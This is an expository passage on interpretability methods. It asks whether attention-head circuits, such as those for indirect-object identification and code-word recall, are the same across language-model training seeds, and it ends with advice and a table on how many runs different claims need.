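Interventions give a more direct comparison of mechanisms across seeds than attention patterns do. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the ten *PolyPythias* runs with 160 million parameters, which differ in both starting weights and batches. One of their tasks is indirect-object identification, where the model should, for example, complete "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna".

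The test ran a model on two prompts with different correct answers, and the outputs of selected heads at the last token were copied from one run to the other. The intervention succeeded if the model then preferred the answer to the prompt that the outputs came from. A set of heads counted as sufficient if this worked for more than 90% of 1,000 prompt pairs.

All ten runs solved the task with 91–99% accuracy, but the smallest sufficient set of heads varied in size. It contained one head in two runs, two heads in four, and three heads in three. In the remaining run, no pair was sufficient, and the smallest set the search found had five heads.

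Some of this variation comes from the 90% cutoff, since a tiny change can move a set across it. But the underlying difference is still large, with the best single head being enough for 99.4% of prompt pairs in one run and only 23.6% in another. These numbers do not show whether the runs use different algorithms, because several heads in one run could share the work that a single head does in another.

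The circuit also changed within a run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of prompt pairs for which the best single head was enough fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. Comparing the final checkpoints of two runs therefore mixes lasting differences between seeds with changes that continue throughout training. Comparing several checkpoints from each run would help separate the two.

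Runs that agree on familiar inputs may also differ on harder ones. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model from six random seeds to remember a code word from earlier in a text. In one run, the attention heads that Xu identified were all in the first of eight layers. In the other five runs, they were in the last three layers. When the code word was further back and there were distractors, the run with first-layer heads reached 33% accuracy, compared with 66% for one of the others. Two runs are too few to link this difference to the location of the heads.

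Heads can't be matched across runs by number, because head 3 in one run has no special relation to head 3 in another. Xu's cross-test matched them this way. Removing the first run's four heads lowered its accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads in the same layer had no effect. Xu then removed the heads with the same numbers from a second run, whose accuracy fell from 53% to 25%, and concluded that both runs use these heads. However, the random control for the second run removed heads only from its last two layers, so removing any four heads from the first layer might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

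### What a circuit found in one run can show

A circuit found in a single run is evidence about that trained model, and it shows that the training recipe can produce such a circuit, but not how often it does. Even the claim about one model needs enough data. He et al. tested how often a smaller, insufficient set of heads would be wrongly judged sufficient. When the set's success rate was at most two percentage points below the cutoff, this happened 38% of the time with 100 prompt pairs and 15% of the time with 2,000. Measurement noise alone could therefore make two identical models appear to have circuits of different sizes.

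Some papers report results over several seeds without retraining the model. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) ran a circuit-finding method with five seeds on protein language models. In ESM-3, 149 of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit appeared in at least four of the five, compared with only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons. These numbers measure how reliably the method selects components in a fixed model. They do not show whether another training run would learn the same circuit, but they help estimate how much of a difference between training runs comes from the method.

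The number of training runs needed depends on the claim. If a mechanism appears in a share $p$ of all possible runs, the chance that it appears in all $n$ independent runs is $p^n$. Using the usual 5% threshold, this gives the following minimum numbers:

| Claim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| This trained model uses this circuit | 1, with enough prompts and suitable controls |
| The recipe can produce different circuits | 2 that differ by more than the measurement error |
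| More than half of runs learn the mechanism | 5, if all of them show it |
| More than 90% of runs learn the mechanism | 29, if all of them show it |

Four or five matching runs can show that a mechanism isn't rare, but they can easily miss an alternative that appears in one run in ten. Researchers should report failed runs separately, because leaving them out limits the claim to successful runs.

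Researchers should match heads by function before comparing their positions across runs. They can test each run for heads with the same role, for example by changing the distance between two related words, and then disable or exchange those heads to confirm that they affect the predictions in the same way. Control heads should come from the same layers of the same run. Researchers can then compare which layers contain the mechanism, when it forms and how many heads implement it. Comparing the weights directly is less informative, because very different weights can produce the same circuit.
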